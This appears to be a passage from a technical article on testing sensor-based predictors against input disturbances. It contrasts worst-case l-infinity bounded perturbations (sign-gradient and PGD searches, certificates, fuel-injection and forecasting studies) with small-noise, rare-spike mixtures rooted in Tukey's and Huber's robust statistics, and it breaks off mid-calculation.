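# Bounded Perturbation Tests for Predictors: Worst-Case Disturbances at the Limit and Small Noise with Rare Large Spikes

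## Predictors, sensor readings and the two disturbance models

A predictor is a trained model that uses recent sensor readings to estimate a present quantity or forecast a future one. Operators use such models to forecast the output of a wind turbine, the oil temperature of a transformer or the concentration of fine particles over a city. Sensors, wiring, clocks and software can each distort the readings before they reach the model, so a model with a low error on clean records may do badly on live data. Engineers can test for this before deployment by altering the inputs and measuring how much the error grows.

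The result depends on which alterations the tester allows. In one test, every reading can change by up to a set limit, and the tester looks for the most harmful combination of changes. Another test alters the readings at random, adding small noise to most and a large spike to a few.

### What a test changes and what it holds fixed

The predictor f receives a window x = (x_1, …, x_n), the n most recent readings with the oldest first, and returns f(x). The target y is the true value that f should have returned. The tester adds a disturbance d = (d_1, …, d_n) and runs the predictor on x + d without changing its trained weights or y.

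*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to four real datasets. Its forecasters read 96 hourly values from each channel (the stream of one sensor). The benchmark corrupts those values and compares the forecast with the future values recorded in the dataset. Because the target stays fixed, any change in error comes from the corrupted input. However, this excludes some real events. A cold front, for example, is not a disturbance under this scheme because it changes the temperature itself, and so changes y as well as x. The scheme also excludes feedback, where a controller acts on a wrong forecast and so changes later readings.

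Clean error is the predictor's error on undisturbed windows that the tester held back from training. It measures how well the predictor generalises to new windows from the same source. Error under disturbed inputs is a narrower and more demanding measure of generalisation, to windows from a changed source where the right answer stays the same. It covers only the disturbances the tester chose, and it loses much of its meaning if the predictor has already trained on them, because the altered windows are then no longer a new kind of input. For that reason Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, discourage training on the corruptions in their image benchmark, and Windmann and colleagues keep the faults available for training separate from the faults they score.

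The degradation ratio, error on disturbed inputs divided by error on clean inputs, can rank models differently from the errors themselves. On a dataset of freeway lane occupancy, Windmann and colleagues compared PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster, with a naive rule that repeats the previous 24 hours. PatchTST had a clean mean squared error of 0.453, against 1.270 for the naive rule. Under the fault that increased each model's error most, the errors were 0.759 and 1.537. The degradation ratio was about 1.68 for PatchTST and 1.21 for the naive rule. The naive rule is more robust by this ratio, but its error is about 2.8 times that of PatchTST on clean inputs and about twice as large under the worst fault. Conversely, a lower error on disturbed inputs does not necessarily mean that the disturbance adds less error. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer ResNet image classifiers had lower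 error on corrupted images than the older AlexNet, but their clean error was also lower, and the change in how much error the corruptions added was negligible. A test report therefore needs both the clean error and the disturbed error.

### The size of a disturbance

The l-infinity norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry:

‖d‖∞ = max(|d_1|, …, |d_n|).

The magnitude bound ε is the most a test may change any single reading, so the permitted disturbances are those with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε. For example, with three temperature readings and ε = 0.5 °C, the disturbances (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) both have norm 0.5 and are permitted, although the second pushes every reading to the limit. The disturbance (0, 0, 0.8) is not permitted because it changes the third reading by more than 0.5 °C, even though it leaves the other two unchanged.

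The l2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, orders these cases differently, at about 0.59 for the first, 0.87 for the second and 0.80 for the third. An l2 bound limits the combined size of the changes to all readings, so a disturbance may concentrate entirely on one reading. An l-infinity bound limits each reading separately, and leaving one unchanged does not allow a larger change to another. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of image networks as models of the brain, makes the same distinction for pixels, noting that an l2-bounded change can appear concentrated on the salient parts of a picture, while an l-infinity bound restricts each pixel separately.

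*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) defines a set of allowed perturbations around each data point and cites the l-infinity ball as a natural choice. For sensor readings, this ball is an n-dimensional cube of side 2ε centred on the clean window. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives one reason for limiting each entry separately. Each input has limited precision, so a model has no good reason to change its output when every change to the input is smaller than that precision. The argument applies well to a thermometer with a stated accuracy of half a degree, but it supports only a small ε. A tester who sets ε far above the instrument's precision needs another justification.

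Testing at a single ε also gives only one point on a curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which deals with classifiers, recommends plotting accuracy against the permitted disturbance size ε. For a predictor of a continuous quantity, the corresponding curve plots error against ε.

When a window mixes several kinds of sensor, testers usually state ε in standardized units so that one value can apply to every channel. They subtract each channel's mean over the training data and divide by its standard deviation. If a thermometer's training readings have a standard deviation of 4 °C and a barometer's have one of 8 hPa, then ε = 0.5 means 2 °C for the thermometer and 4 hPa for the barometer. But the standard deviation reflects how much the weather varies and is a poor guide to how large either instrument's errors are. Windmann and colleagues, who standardize this way, warn that equal normalized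 severity need not mean equal physical fault size.

### Worst-case and average-case error

For one window x with target y, the worst-case error is the largest error that any permitted disturbance can cause:

max |f(x + d) − y| over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε.

The average-case error is the expected error when d comes from a stated probability distribution:

E |f(x + d) − y|.

The worst-case test requires only a set of disturbances, while the test with small noise and rare large spikes also requires the probability of each disturbance. A predictor passes either test if its error stays within a tolerance that the tester fixed beforehand. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), which addresses evaluation for the US Department of Defense, advises evaluators to report performance under both kinds of perturbation.

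When a predictor is scored over many windows, the maximum over disturbances can go inside or outside the average over the data. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) places it inside, so each window is tested with the disturbance that is worst for it. Hendrycks and Dietterich place it outside in their formula for classifiers. Read literally, their formula uses the one disturbance that does the most damage across all inputs, which is a milder test. Sensor streams need something in between because successive windows overlap. The last reading of one window is the second-to-last of the next, and a search that treats each window separately may raise that reading by ε in one and lower it by ε in the other. No single recorded stream contains both values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore requires the same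 change to a given time step in every window that contains it.

The two errors also require different methods to compute. Random draws estimate the average-case error, and more draws make the estimate more precise. For a neural network, the exact maximum is usually infeasible to compute, as Robey and colleagues point out, because the error is not a concave function of the disturbance and a search can stop at a local maximum that is smaller than the true one. The error that a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error.

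### Saturated perturbations

A saturated perturbation changes every reading by exactly +ε or −ε, so only the signs remain to be chosen. For a window of n readings, there are 2^n such disturbances, which are the corners of the cube. A window of 100 readings has about 1.3 × 10^30 of them, far too many to try one by one.

The fast gradient sign method picks one corner directly. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) sets it out, the method computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the inputs, keeps only the sign of each entry and multiplies by ε:

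d = ε · sign(∇_x J),

where J is the loss. A positive entry means that raising the reading raises the loss, so the reading goes up by ε; a negative entry sends it down by ε. The result is saturated unless some entry of the gradient is exactly zero. For a linear predictor some saturated perturbation always does the most harm, which is one reason for testing at the corners at all.

The word "saturated" has another meaning in instrumentation, where a saturated sensor is one that clips because its reading has reached the end of its range. If a sensor can record nothing above 1.0 and the true values are 0.5, 1.4 and 2.2, it records 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0. The disturbance is then (0, −0.4, −1.2), which is zero while the true value is in range and otherwise as large as the excess. A saturated perturbation with ε = 0.4 could instead turn the same true values into 0.9, 1.0 and 2.6, because ε limits the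 change to each reading and the readings themselves may take any value. Windmann and colleagues include clipping among the faults they reserve for training, as a clamp that tightens from 3 standardized units to 1.

### Spike mixtures

A spike mixture is a random disturbance. For each reading, the tester independently draws small noise with probability 1 − p or a large spike with probability p, so most entries of d are close to zero and a few are large. The relation between the two tests depends on how large a spike may be compared with ε, which the definition does not specify.

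In the capped version, no spike exceeds the ε of the worst-case test, so every draw lies inside the same cube as the saturated perturbations. But only a few readings change by a large amount, and those readings and their directions are chosen at random instead of by a search.

In the uncapped version, ε applies only to ordinary noise, and spikes exceed it. A draw with even one spike lies outside the cube, so a worst-case test at ε does not cover it. The spikes may also have a limit, such as the range of the instrument, but that limit is larger than ε.

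Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2026), in *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control*, use the uncapped kind of noise. They study whether one can establish from noisy measurements that a system switching between several linear laws is stable, and do not test a trained predictor. In one setting the noise is uniform within a ball of radius 0.1. In another it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.001, which rises to 1 with probability 1/250. The initial states have length 1, so a typical outlier is larger than the state it corrupts. Unlike in the definition above, an outlier affects all five components of a measurement at once.

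Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so no finite ε bounds it. Vuille and colleagues instead pair a size W with an upper limit on the probability that the noise exceeds it. For their mixture they take W = 0.004 and a probability of about 0.01, of which 0.004 comes from the outliers and the rest from the tail of the ordinary noise. This limits how often larger disturbances may occur, but not their size.

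The spike scenario of Windmann and colleagues adds a spike of up to 7.5 standardized units at one time step of each affected channel. This is large compared with their separate noise scenario, which has a standard deviation of at most 1. Each affected channel gets exactly one spike, whereas in a spike mixture the number is random. Real sensors also fail in other ways, including drift, frozen values and gaps.

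### A running example

In a simple example for comparing the two models, the window holds n = 100 readings of a quantity that stays constant at c, and the target y is also c. The magnitude bound is ε = 1, so a saturated perturbation moves each reading to c + 1 or c − 1.

In the spike mixture, each reading has probability p = 0.02 of receiving a spike, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Otherwise it receives ordinary noise, uniform between −0.1 and +0.1. A window contains two spikes on average. This is the capped version, because the spikes' magnitude equals ε = 1. It becomes the uncapped version if the tester lowers ε to 0.1, the limit of the ordinary noise, or keeps ε = 1 and makes the spikes larger.

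Four predictors serve for comparison.

| Predictor | Output | Readings it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | x_n | the latest one |
| Mean | (x_1 + … + x_n)/n | all, with equal weight |
| Median | midpoint of the 50th and 51st readings in order of size | all, through their order |
| Two-point extrapolator | 2x_n − x_(n−1) | the latest two |

The extrapolator draws a straight line through the last two readings and extends it by one step. The extrapolator, the last value and the mean are linear because each multiplies the readings by fixed weights and adds the results. The median is not linear, because which readings it uses depends on their order by size.

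None of the four predictors needs training, so they are simpler than the models engineers deploy, but not all of them are weak baselines. Chronos-2, a large forecasting model used without further training, only matched the last-value rule in clean error on the air-quality data of Windmann and colleagues, and did worse than the rule on their wind-turbine data. On a signal with a steady trend, the four would differ even before any disturbance, because the extrapolator follows the trend while the mean and median lag behind it.

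A constant level c removes that difference because all four predictors return exactly c on the clean window. Their clean error is therefore zero, and any error under a disturbance comes from the disturbance alone. The degradation ratio would divide by zero, so the comparison has to use the absolute error |f(x + d) − c|.

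## The case for testing at the magnitude limit

A worst-case test requires only a bound on the size of an instrument's errors, not their probability distribution. This is useful because engineers may know the bound without knowing the distribution. For example, a manufacturer may guarantee that a thermometer reads within half a degree of the truth without knowing how often the error reaches 0.4 degrees, or whether a reading that is too high at noon will still be too high an hour later.

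If the worst-case error over all disturbances with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε stays within the tolerance, so does the error under any disturbance in that set and the average error under any distribution over it. A pass therefore also covers correlated disturbances. For example, a miscalibrated sensor may shift all 100 readings in a window by the same amount, whereas a random test that chooses each sign independently would produce 100 equal signs about once in 6 × 10^29 draws.

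The argument holds even without an attacker. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) apply it to a model that estimates how much fuel has entered an engine. They grant that a worst-case disturbance may never occur in service, but they use the worst case to specify how accurate the model will be under any noise up to a given size.

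### Bounds in place of distributions

Control engineers developed this way of reasoning in the late 1960s to estimate the state of a system, such as an aircraft's position and speed, from imperfect measurements. The usual methods treated the measurement errors as random, with known statistics. In *Recursive state estimation*, Schweppe (1968) assumed nothing about the errors, or the inputs acting on the system, except bounds on their magnitude or their energy (the sum of their squares over time). His estimate is a set of possible states, because bounds alone give no reason to prefer one state in the set to another.

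For example, suppose two thermometers in the same tank, each accurate to within 0.5 °C, read 20.2 °C and 20.6 °C. The first allows true temperatures from 19.7 to 20.7 °C and the second from 20.1 to 21.1 °C, so the temperature lies between 20.1 and 20.7 °C, however probable the different errors within those limits are.

For a system that changes over time, the exact set is usually impractical to calculate. Schweppe therefore tracked an ellipsoid that always contains the true state but may also contain states that the measurements rule out. He acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated the algorithm's performance. His motivating problem was tracking an evasive target, where an opponent actually chooses the disturbance.

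Hans Witsenhausen worked on sets of possible states at about the same time. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) then showed that the states compatible with the observations form an ellipsoid when the disturbances have an energy limit. For instantaneous limits, which restrict each disturbance at each moment as the magnitude bound ε does, they derived an ellipsoid that encloses the set of compatible states.

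Bounds can also describe uncertainties that have no natural distribution. Hanebeck and Horn, in *New Results for State Estimation*, list geometric tolerances, inequality constraints between state variables, and bounded noise sources whose errors may be correlated. Their estimator accepts these alongside ordinary random noise, so an engineer can use a known distribution for one error source and a bound for another.

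The weak point of the approach is the bound. If a third thermometer in the tank reads 25.0, it allows only temperatures from 24.5 to 25.5, and no temperature fits all three readings. The engineer learns that at least one bound is wrong but no longer has an estimate. A worst-case test of a predictor does not show when its bound is wrong. If real errors exceed ε, the test result is still correct for disturbances up to ε but does not apply to larger ones.

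### The worst case of a linear predictor

For a linear predictor, the worst case has an exact formula. The predictor returns f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b, where the w_i are fixed weights and b is a constant. Let r = f(x) − y be its clean error on a window, with the sign kept. On the disturbed window the error is

f(x + d) − y = r + w_1d_1 + … + w_nd_n.

Since no |d_i| exceeds ε, the term w_id_i can be no larger in size than ε|w_i|. It reaches that size when d_i is +ε or −ε. To push the error upwards, the tester raises every reading with a positive weight and lowers every reading with a negative one, so that all the terms add. Reversing every sign pushes the error downwards. The tester picks the direction in which the clean error already points, which gives

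worst-case error = |r| + ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|).

The tester can therefore write down a saturated perturbation that does the most harm, without any search. The results below are for the running example, where the clean error is zero and ε = 1.

| Predictor | A worst disturbance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | latest reading +1 | 1 |
| Mean | every reading +1 | 1 |
| Median | every reading +1 | 1 |
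| Two-point extrapolator | latest reading +1, the one before it −1 | 3 |

The mean has 100 weights of 1/100, which add up to 1. The extrapolator has weights of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, and its disturbed output is 2(c + 1) − (c − 1) = c + 3. The median needs a separate argument because it is not linear. If every reading moves by at most 1, the 50th and 51st smallest readings also move by at most 1, and so does the median. Raising every reading by 1 moves the median by exactly 1.

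The mean of 100 readings scores no better than the last reading alone, because averaging reduces errors only when they partly cancel, and the same offset of +1 in every reading does not cancel. The worst disturbance for the mean is therefore an ordinary calibration error.

The extrapolator does worse because it has a negative weight. If a linear predictor with b = 0 returns c whenever every reading in the window is c, its weights add up to 1. If the negative weights total −N, the positive ones must total 1 + N, so the absolute values add up to 1 + 2N. A weighted average has no negative weights, so it always scores 1. A predictor that follows trends by subtracting older readings from newer ones scores 1 plus twice the total weight it subtracts.

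Recursive filters show how far the worst case can lie from typical behaviour. Suppose a filter multiplies its previous output by 0.9 and adds the new reading. A disturbance of size 1 then contributes 1 to the output at once, 0.9 one step later, 0.81 after two steps and 0.9^k after k steps. The worst-case gain is the sum of these contributions:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the disturbances are independent with mean zero, their variances add, and the root-mean-square gain is the square root of the sum of squares:

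√(1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …) = √(1/0.19) ≈ 2.29.

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore produces an output error with a standard deviation of about 0.23, while a constant offset of 0.1 eventually produces an error of 1. The error from the offset reaches 90% of its final value within 22 readings. An engineer who assumed independence and allowed for an error of 0.23 would underestimate the error by a factor of more than four if the sensor drifted to one side and stayed there.

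The figure 2.29 is also a worst-case output error, for disturbances whose energy (the sum of their squares) is at most 1. An energy limit suits a brief shock, but a disturbance that never dies away has unlimited energy. In 1986, Mathukumalli Vidyasagar posed the problem of designing controllers for such persistent disturbances, and Munther Dahleh and J. Boyd Pearson soon developed solutions. In their approach, l1-optimal control, the designer chooses the controller that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the response. For the filter above, that sum is the gain of 10.

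Machine-learning researchers reached the same formula from a different problem. A neural network is not linear, but for a small disturbance d its loss J(x + d) is approximately J(x) + d · ∇J(x), which is linear in d. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the fast gradient sign method as the exact solution of this approximate problem. The method matches the signs of the gradient entries, which take the place of the weights. How accurate the solution is for the real network depends on how close the loss is to linear over a distance of ε.

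### When the worst case lies at a corner

Sign matching always leads to a corner of the cube. Any loss that is a convex function of the disturbance also reaches its maximum at a corner. Convex means that the loss at any point between two others is never above the straight line joining their values. If we change only the first entry of a disturbance in the cube, the loss at one of the two ends, −ε or +ε, is therefore at least as high as at the starting point, so we can move the entry to that end without lowering the loss. Repeating this for each remaining entry leads to a corner where the loss is at least as high as at the start.

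The absolute or squared error of a linear predictor is convex in this sense. Convexity is sufficient for the worst case to lie at a corner, but not necessary. The median's error is not convex, yet its worst case also lies at a corner, because raising a reading can never lower the median. The median is therefore highest when all readings are at the top of their permitted ranges and lowest when all are at the bottom.

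A neural network need have neither property. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one by zero:

f(x) = c + ReLU(x − c) − 2·ReLU(x − c − 0.5).

Let the clean reading and the target both be c, with ε = 1. At d = −1, both units return zero, so the error is zero. At d = 1, the first unit returns 1 and the second returns 0.5, so the output is c + 1 − 1 = c and the error is also zero. At d = 0.5, however, the output is c + 0.5. A test that tried only the two corners would find zero error for a predictor whose worst-case error is 0.5.

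The example is artificial, but its units are common. Testing only saturated perturbations is therefore exact for linear predictors but an approximation that needs evidence for neural networks.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can also find disturbances inside the cube. It takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, instead of the fast gradient sign method's single large step. Despite its name, it performs gradient ascent when testers use it to increase a loss. A typical version for an l-infinity bound works as follows.

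1. Choose a random starting disturbance d, with each entry between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the disturbed window x + d.
3. Add a fixed step α to each entry whose gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Reset any entry above +ε to +ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and record the largest error found.

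On the two-unit network, with α = 0.25 and a start at d = 0.2, the search moves to 0.45, then to 0.70, where the slope has reversed, then back to 0.45. It keeps alternating between those two points and reports an error of 0.45, slightly below the true maximum of 0.5. If the search starts at d = −0.3, the gradient is zero, so it never moves and reports an error of zero. Half of all random starts fail this way, so testers usually repeat the search from several starting points.

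The step size also affects how much of the permitted range a test can reach. For readings with a limit of 1%, Wong and colleagues used ten steps of 0.25%, which add up to 2.5%, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 2% from any starting point. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* reports experiments with ten steps of one tenth of the limit, ε. From a random start, an entry can then move by at most ε in total, so one that starts at −0.5ε can get no further than +0.5ε.

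This probably explains an unexpected result in those experiments. When the researchers attacked each window of a road-traffic dataset separately, PGD raised the mean squared error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, by 59.57%, while the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it by 85.88%. An iterative method that started from zero also raised it by 85.88%, as it would if the gradient signs never changed and its ten small steps reached the same corner as the single large step. A small error increase under PGD can therefore reflect the search settings as much as the predictor's robustness.

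### How often searches end at a corner

Moon and colleagues ran PGD until it converged on an adversarially trained image classifier, meaning one trained on inputs that a search had altered to raise its error. With a limit of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the final disturbances lay mostly at the corners of the cube. The researchers found similar results on ImageNet, a larger image collection.

This is partly due to the method. Each step moves every entry by the same distance, so an entry whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit and stays there. The result shows that the gradient signs were mostly stable, which is weaker than showing that the true maximum lies at a corner.

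A search confined to the corners gives a more informative comparison. Moon and colleagues treated the choice of signs as a choice of which pixels to raise by ε, with the rest lowered by ε. Their algorithm switches pixels between the two groups whenever that increases the loss, first in large blocks and then in smaller ones. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. On 1,000 images that the adversarially trained classifier had labelled correctly, the corner search caused an error on 48.0%, against 47.2% for a 20-step PGD search. Excluding the interior of the cube therefore did not measurably weaken the search in this case, although the corner search needed 1,261 queries on average.

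On ImageNet, with an ordinary classifier and a limit of 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the corner search succeeded on 98.5% of images and PGD on 99.9%. With a limit of 0.01, the rates were 81.3% and 99.5%. The wider gap at 0.01 may come from the restriction to corners, the lack of gradients or the cap of 10,000 queries. The experiment does not separate these causes.

Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, compared five gradient-free methods for making an image classifier choose a particular wrong class. Two of them, the algorithm of Moon and colleagues and Square, search only the corners. Square does this by setting random square blocks of pixels to +ε or −ε. On small images with a limit of 0.05, Square succeeded in 97% of cases within 1,000 queries and the algorithm of Moon and colleagues in 94%.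 A method that fits a simple model to the loss, and may use the interior, reached 88%.

The advantage was less clear at small limits. At the smallest limit that Ughi and colleagues tested on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the model-fitting method succeeded 1.42 times as often as Square. They concluded that corner searches generally work better but that testers should use as wide a range of methods as possible.

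These results are several years old and concern image classifiers. For forecasters, steps based on gradient signs were still standard in 2026. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes the l-infinity norm as the most common limit on such attacks, and its new method and most of the methods it compares use sign steps. This is a practical reason to use saturated perturbations as a strong first test, but it does not show that a forecaster's worst case lies at a corner.

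### Searches give lower limits and certificates give upper ones

A search may miss the most harmful disturbance, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no permitted disturbance can push the error above a stated value, which may be higher than the true worst-case error.

The two-unit network shows how a simple certificate works. As d ranges from −1 to 1, the first ReLU unit returns a value between 0 and 1, and the second returns a value between 0 and 0.5. The output minus c equals the first value minus twice the second, so it must lie between −1 and 1, which proves that the error never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because it allows the first unit to return 1 while the second returns 0, and no single d can do both. The true maximum error is 0.5, and the largest error the search found was 0.45.

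The search alone would show that this predictor fails at a tolerance of 0.4, and the certificate alone would show that it passes at 1.2. At 0.8 the predictor passes, but neither method can establish this, so the tester needs a stronger search or a tighter proof.

### The fuel-injection sensor

Wong and colleagues computed a search result, an exact worst case and a certificate for the same predictors. Their virtual sensor is a neural network that estimates injected fuel from a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. It has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units because it has to fit in an engine controller. They trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000, with all inputs and outputs scaled between 0 and 1.

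The limits are based on noise levels observed in the sensors, at 1% for each reading in the series and 0.1% for the second sensor. The argument for bounds requires this kind of justification for ε. The error measure is mean relative error, the average of |f(x) − y|/|y|.

For the certificate, they computed a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on the network's output over all permitted disturbances. The squared error is then at most the larger of (ℓ − y)² and (u − y)². Robust training minimizes this bound instead of the ordinary error. Because the network is so small, the researchers could also find the exact worst case with mixed-integer linear programming, which accounts for whether each ReLU unit is on or off. Verifying all the test examples for one model took 15 to 20 minutes.

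| Training | Clean error | PGD search | Exact worst case | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| With random noise added | 6.79% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Robust for large quantities only | 6.53% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Two results support worst-case testing. Disturbances within the observed noise levels could raise the standard model's error more than sixfold, while random noise within the same limits raised it only to 8.76%. The PGD search also found about 96% of the exact worst-case error for the standard model, though the remaining gap could still hide a failure. With a tolerance of 45%, the search would have found no failure in a model whose worst-case error is 45.63%.

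Robust training reduced the worst case by almost two thirds and brought the search and the certificate to within half a percentage point of each other. It also raised the clean error from 6.61% to 10.78%. An operator whose sensors seldom produce harmful combinations of errors would have to accept this higher error every day for protection that is seldom needed. The table also gives no evidence about faults larger than the noise limits, such as a stuck sensor.

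The best-known figures from this work, a guaranteed error of 10.69% and a clean error of 3%, apply only to quantities between 0.6 and 1.0. They come from the model in the last row, which the researchers trained to be robust only in that range, where accuracy mattered most to them. The standard model has a guaranteed error of 17.78% and a clean error of 2.7% in the same range, so the targeted training lowered the guaranteed error by about seven percentage points and raised the clean error by only 0.3 points. The targeted model is poorly protected outside that range, and its exact worst-case error for quantities below 0.2 is 107.48%.

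The 10.69% is also an average. For the targeted model, the exact worst case averages 11.97% for quantities from 0.6 to 0.8 and 9.03% for those from 0.8 to 1.0. These combine to 10.69% if about 56% of the examples fall in the lower band, and the same proportion reproduces the standard model's 17.78%. The bound for each test example is proven, but some bounds can be well above 10.69%, and the proofs do not cover windows outside the test set.

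Scale was also a limitation. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that methods for training provably robust networks were largely confined to medium-sized networks. Their exact method was feasible because the network had only 32 hidden units.

### Overlapping windows

A forecaster's successive input windows overlap, so separate worst-case searches can change the same reading in contradictory ways. Averaging their results may therefore give an error that no single series of readings could produce. This objection does not apply to tests on single images.

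Whether a single stream can produce the worst case in every window depends on the predictor. The two-point extrapolator makes its largest error when the last two disturbances have opposite signs. A stream that alternates between +1 and −1 meets this condition in every window, so the extrapolator's error always has magnitude 3, with alternating sign. For the mean and the median, a constant offset is the worst case in every window. Requiring the stream to be consistent doesn't reduce the worst-case error of any of the four example predictors.

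Other predictors do gain, such as one that returns x_n + x_(n−1) − x_(n−2), which also has a worst-case error of 3 at ε = 1. The error reaches 3 only when the last two disturbances share a sign and the one before them has the opposite sign. For the next window to reach 3 as well, the two that shared a sign would have to differ. An error of 3 can therefore never occur twice in a row, and the largest average error that a single stream can cause is 2, whereas treating the windows separately gives 3.

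*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* measures this effect on trained forecasters, using an attack that meets its consistency requirement. For each reading, the attack adds up the gradients from every window that contains it (up to 96 windows) and raises or lowers the reading according to the sign of the total. It repeats this process ten times, carrying over part of the direction from earlier rounds. Each reading may change by at most 10% of its own value, so larger readings may change by more.

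On the road-traffic dataset, this attack raised TimesNet's mean squared error by 15.48%, compared with 85.88% for the fast gradient sign method when it could perturb each window separately. The objection is largely right about the size of the effect for this model, because most of the reported increase depended on data that no sensor could produce.

Consistent disturbances still raise forecasting error, and simpler methods underestimate by how much. Picking one of the conflicting disturbances at random for each time step makes the older attacks consistent, but the fast gradient sign method then raised the error of TimesNet by only 3.8%, and PGD raised it by only 2.8%. Averaged over four forecasters, the unified attack raised the mean squared error by 10.9% on transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The largest increase was 55.6%, for iTransformer on electricity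 consumption. The unified attack searches for the worst disturbance and may not find it, so these figures are lower limits on the damage a consistent disturbance could do.

The separate worst cases still have one legitimate use, which is to show an operator how wrong a single forecast could be when a single decision depends on it, such as how much power to buy for the next day. The worst disturbance for one window is a possible sensor record on its own. Consistency across windows matters when the tester averages over many of them or when a decision depends on several successive forecasts.

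## The case for small noise with rare large spikes

A worst-case test gives full weight to a harmful disturbance however rare it is. Supporters of the spike mixture argue that most sensor readings are nearly right and a few are grossly wrong, so a test should reproduce that pattern and weight each disturbance by how often it occurs. In the running example, one worst disturbance for the mean raises all 100 readings by 1. Under the spike mixture, each reading has a 0.01 probability of receiving a +1 spike, so the whole disturbance has a probability of 10^−200. Guarding against such events can also make a predictor less accurate under ordinary conditions. Robust training raised the clean error of the fuel-injection sensor by more than half.

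### Tukey's contaminated samples and Huber's model

The argument has its roots in statistics. In 1960 John Tukey studied samples from a normal distribution with a small admixture of a wider one. If p is the fraction of contaminated readings, each reading follows

(1 − p)·N(0, 1) + p·N(0, 9),

where N(0, v) is the normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. The wider distribution has three times the standard deviation of the narrower one. As Kafadar (2003) recounts in *John Tukey and Robustness*, Tukey had learned from his mentor Charles Winsor to beware of extreme readings, and especially of giving them high weight. The standard deviation gives them high weight because it squares every deviation. Some of Tukey's colleagues disagreed that this was a serious problem, and he began the work on contaminated samples to supply facts for the dispute.

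Tukey compared the standard deviation with the mean deviation, which averages the absolute deviations without squaring them. For purely normal readings, the mean deviation is 88% as efficient in large samples, so the standard deviation of 88 readings is about as precise as the mean deviation of 100. The large-sample variances of the two estimates, relative to the squares of the quantities they estimate, are

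standard deviation: (κ − 1)/(4n)
mean deviation: (σ²/δ² − 1)/n.

Here σ² is the variance of the readings and δ is their average absolute deviation. The kurtosis κ is the average fourth power of the deviations, divided by σ⁴. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and rises when rare large values account for much of the variance. For Tukey's mixture, σ² = 1 + 8p, the average fourth power is 3(1 + 80p), and δ = √(2/π)·(1 + 2p).

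Without contamination, the two formulas give 0.500/n and 0.571/n, and their ratio is the 88% figure. At p = 0.0018, or fewer than two contaminated readings in a thousand, they give 0.584/n and 0.582/n, so the mean deviation is already slightly more precise. At p = 0.05 it is about twice as efficient. Stigler (2010) observes that Tukey's paper is best known for this example.

Such light contamination is also hard to notice. Among 1,000 purely normal readings, about 2.7 lie more than three standard deviations from the centre, and contamination at p = 0.0018 adds only about 0.6. Tukey thought statisticians would detect gross departures from normality anyway, so the practical danger came from departures they could barely detect or not detect at all. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with recognizing this sensitivity, although others had used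 the component ideas earlier. Simon Newcomb modelled measurement errors with mixtures of normal distributions in 1886, and Arthur Eddington noticed in 1914 that the mean absolute error could do better in practice.

In 1964 Peter Huber replaced the wider normal distribution with an unknown one. In his gross-error model, the readings follow

F = (1 − p)Φ + pH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, p is known, and H may be any symmetric distribution. Huber looked for the estimator of the centre whose large-sample variance is smallest under the least favourable H. The solution is the value T that minimizes the sum of ρ(x_i − T), where ρ(t) = t²/2 for deviations smaller than a threshold k and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 for larger ones. Small deviations count as they do in the mean, while a large one can pull the estimate only as hard as a deviation of size k. The threshold depends on p. The mean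 is the limiting case for p = 0 and the median for p = 1.

Huber's model specifies how often gross errors occur but not how large they are, and some later guarantees also place no limits on a rare part of the disturbance. A spike-mixture test needs more information, because the tester has to choose the distribution H before drawing spikes from it.

### What the spikes contribute

In the running example, ordinary noise is uniform between −0.1 and +0.1 and spikes are +1 or −1. Uniform noise between −a and +a has variance a²/3, so the variance of the disturbance to one reading is

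σ² = 0.98 × 0.1²/3 + 0.02 × 1² ≈ 0.0033 + 0.0200 = 0.0233.

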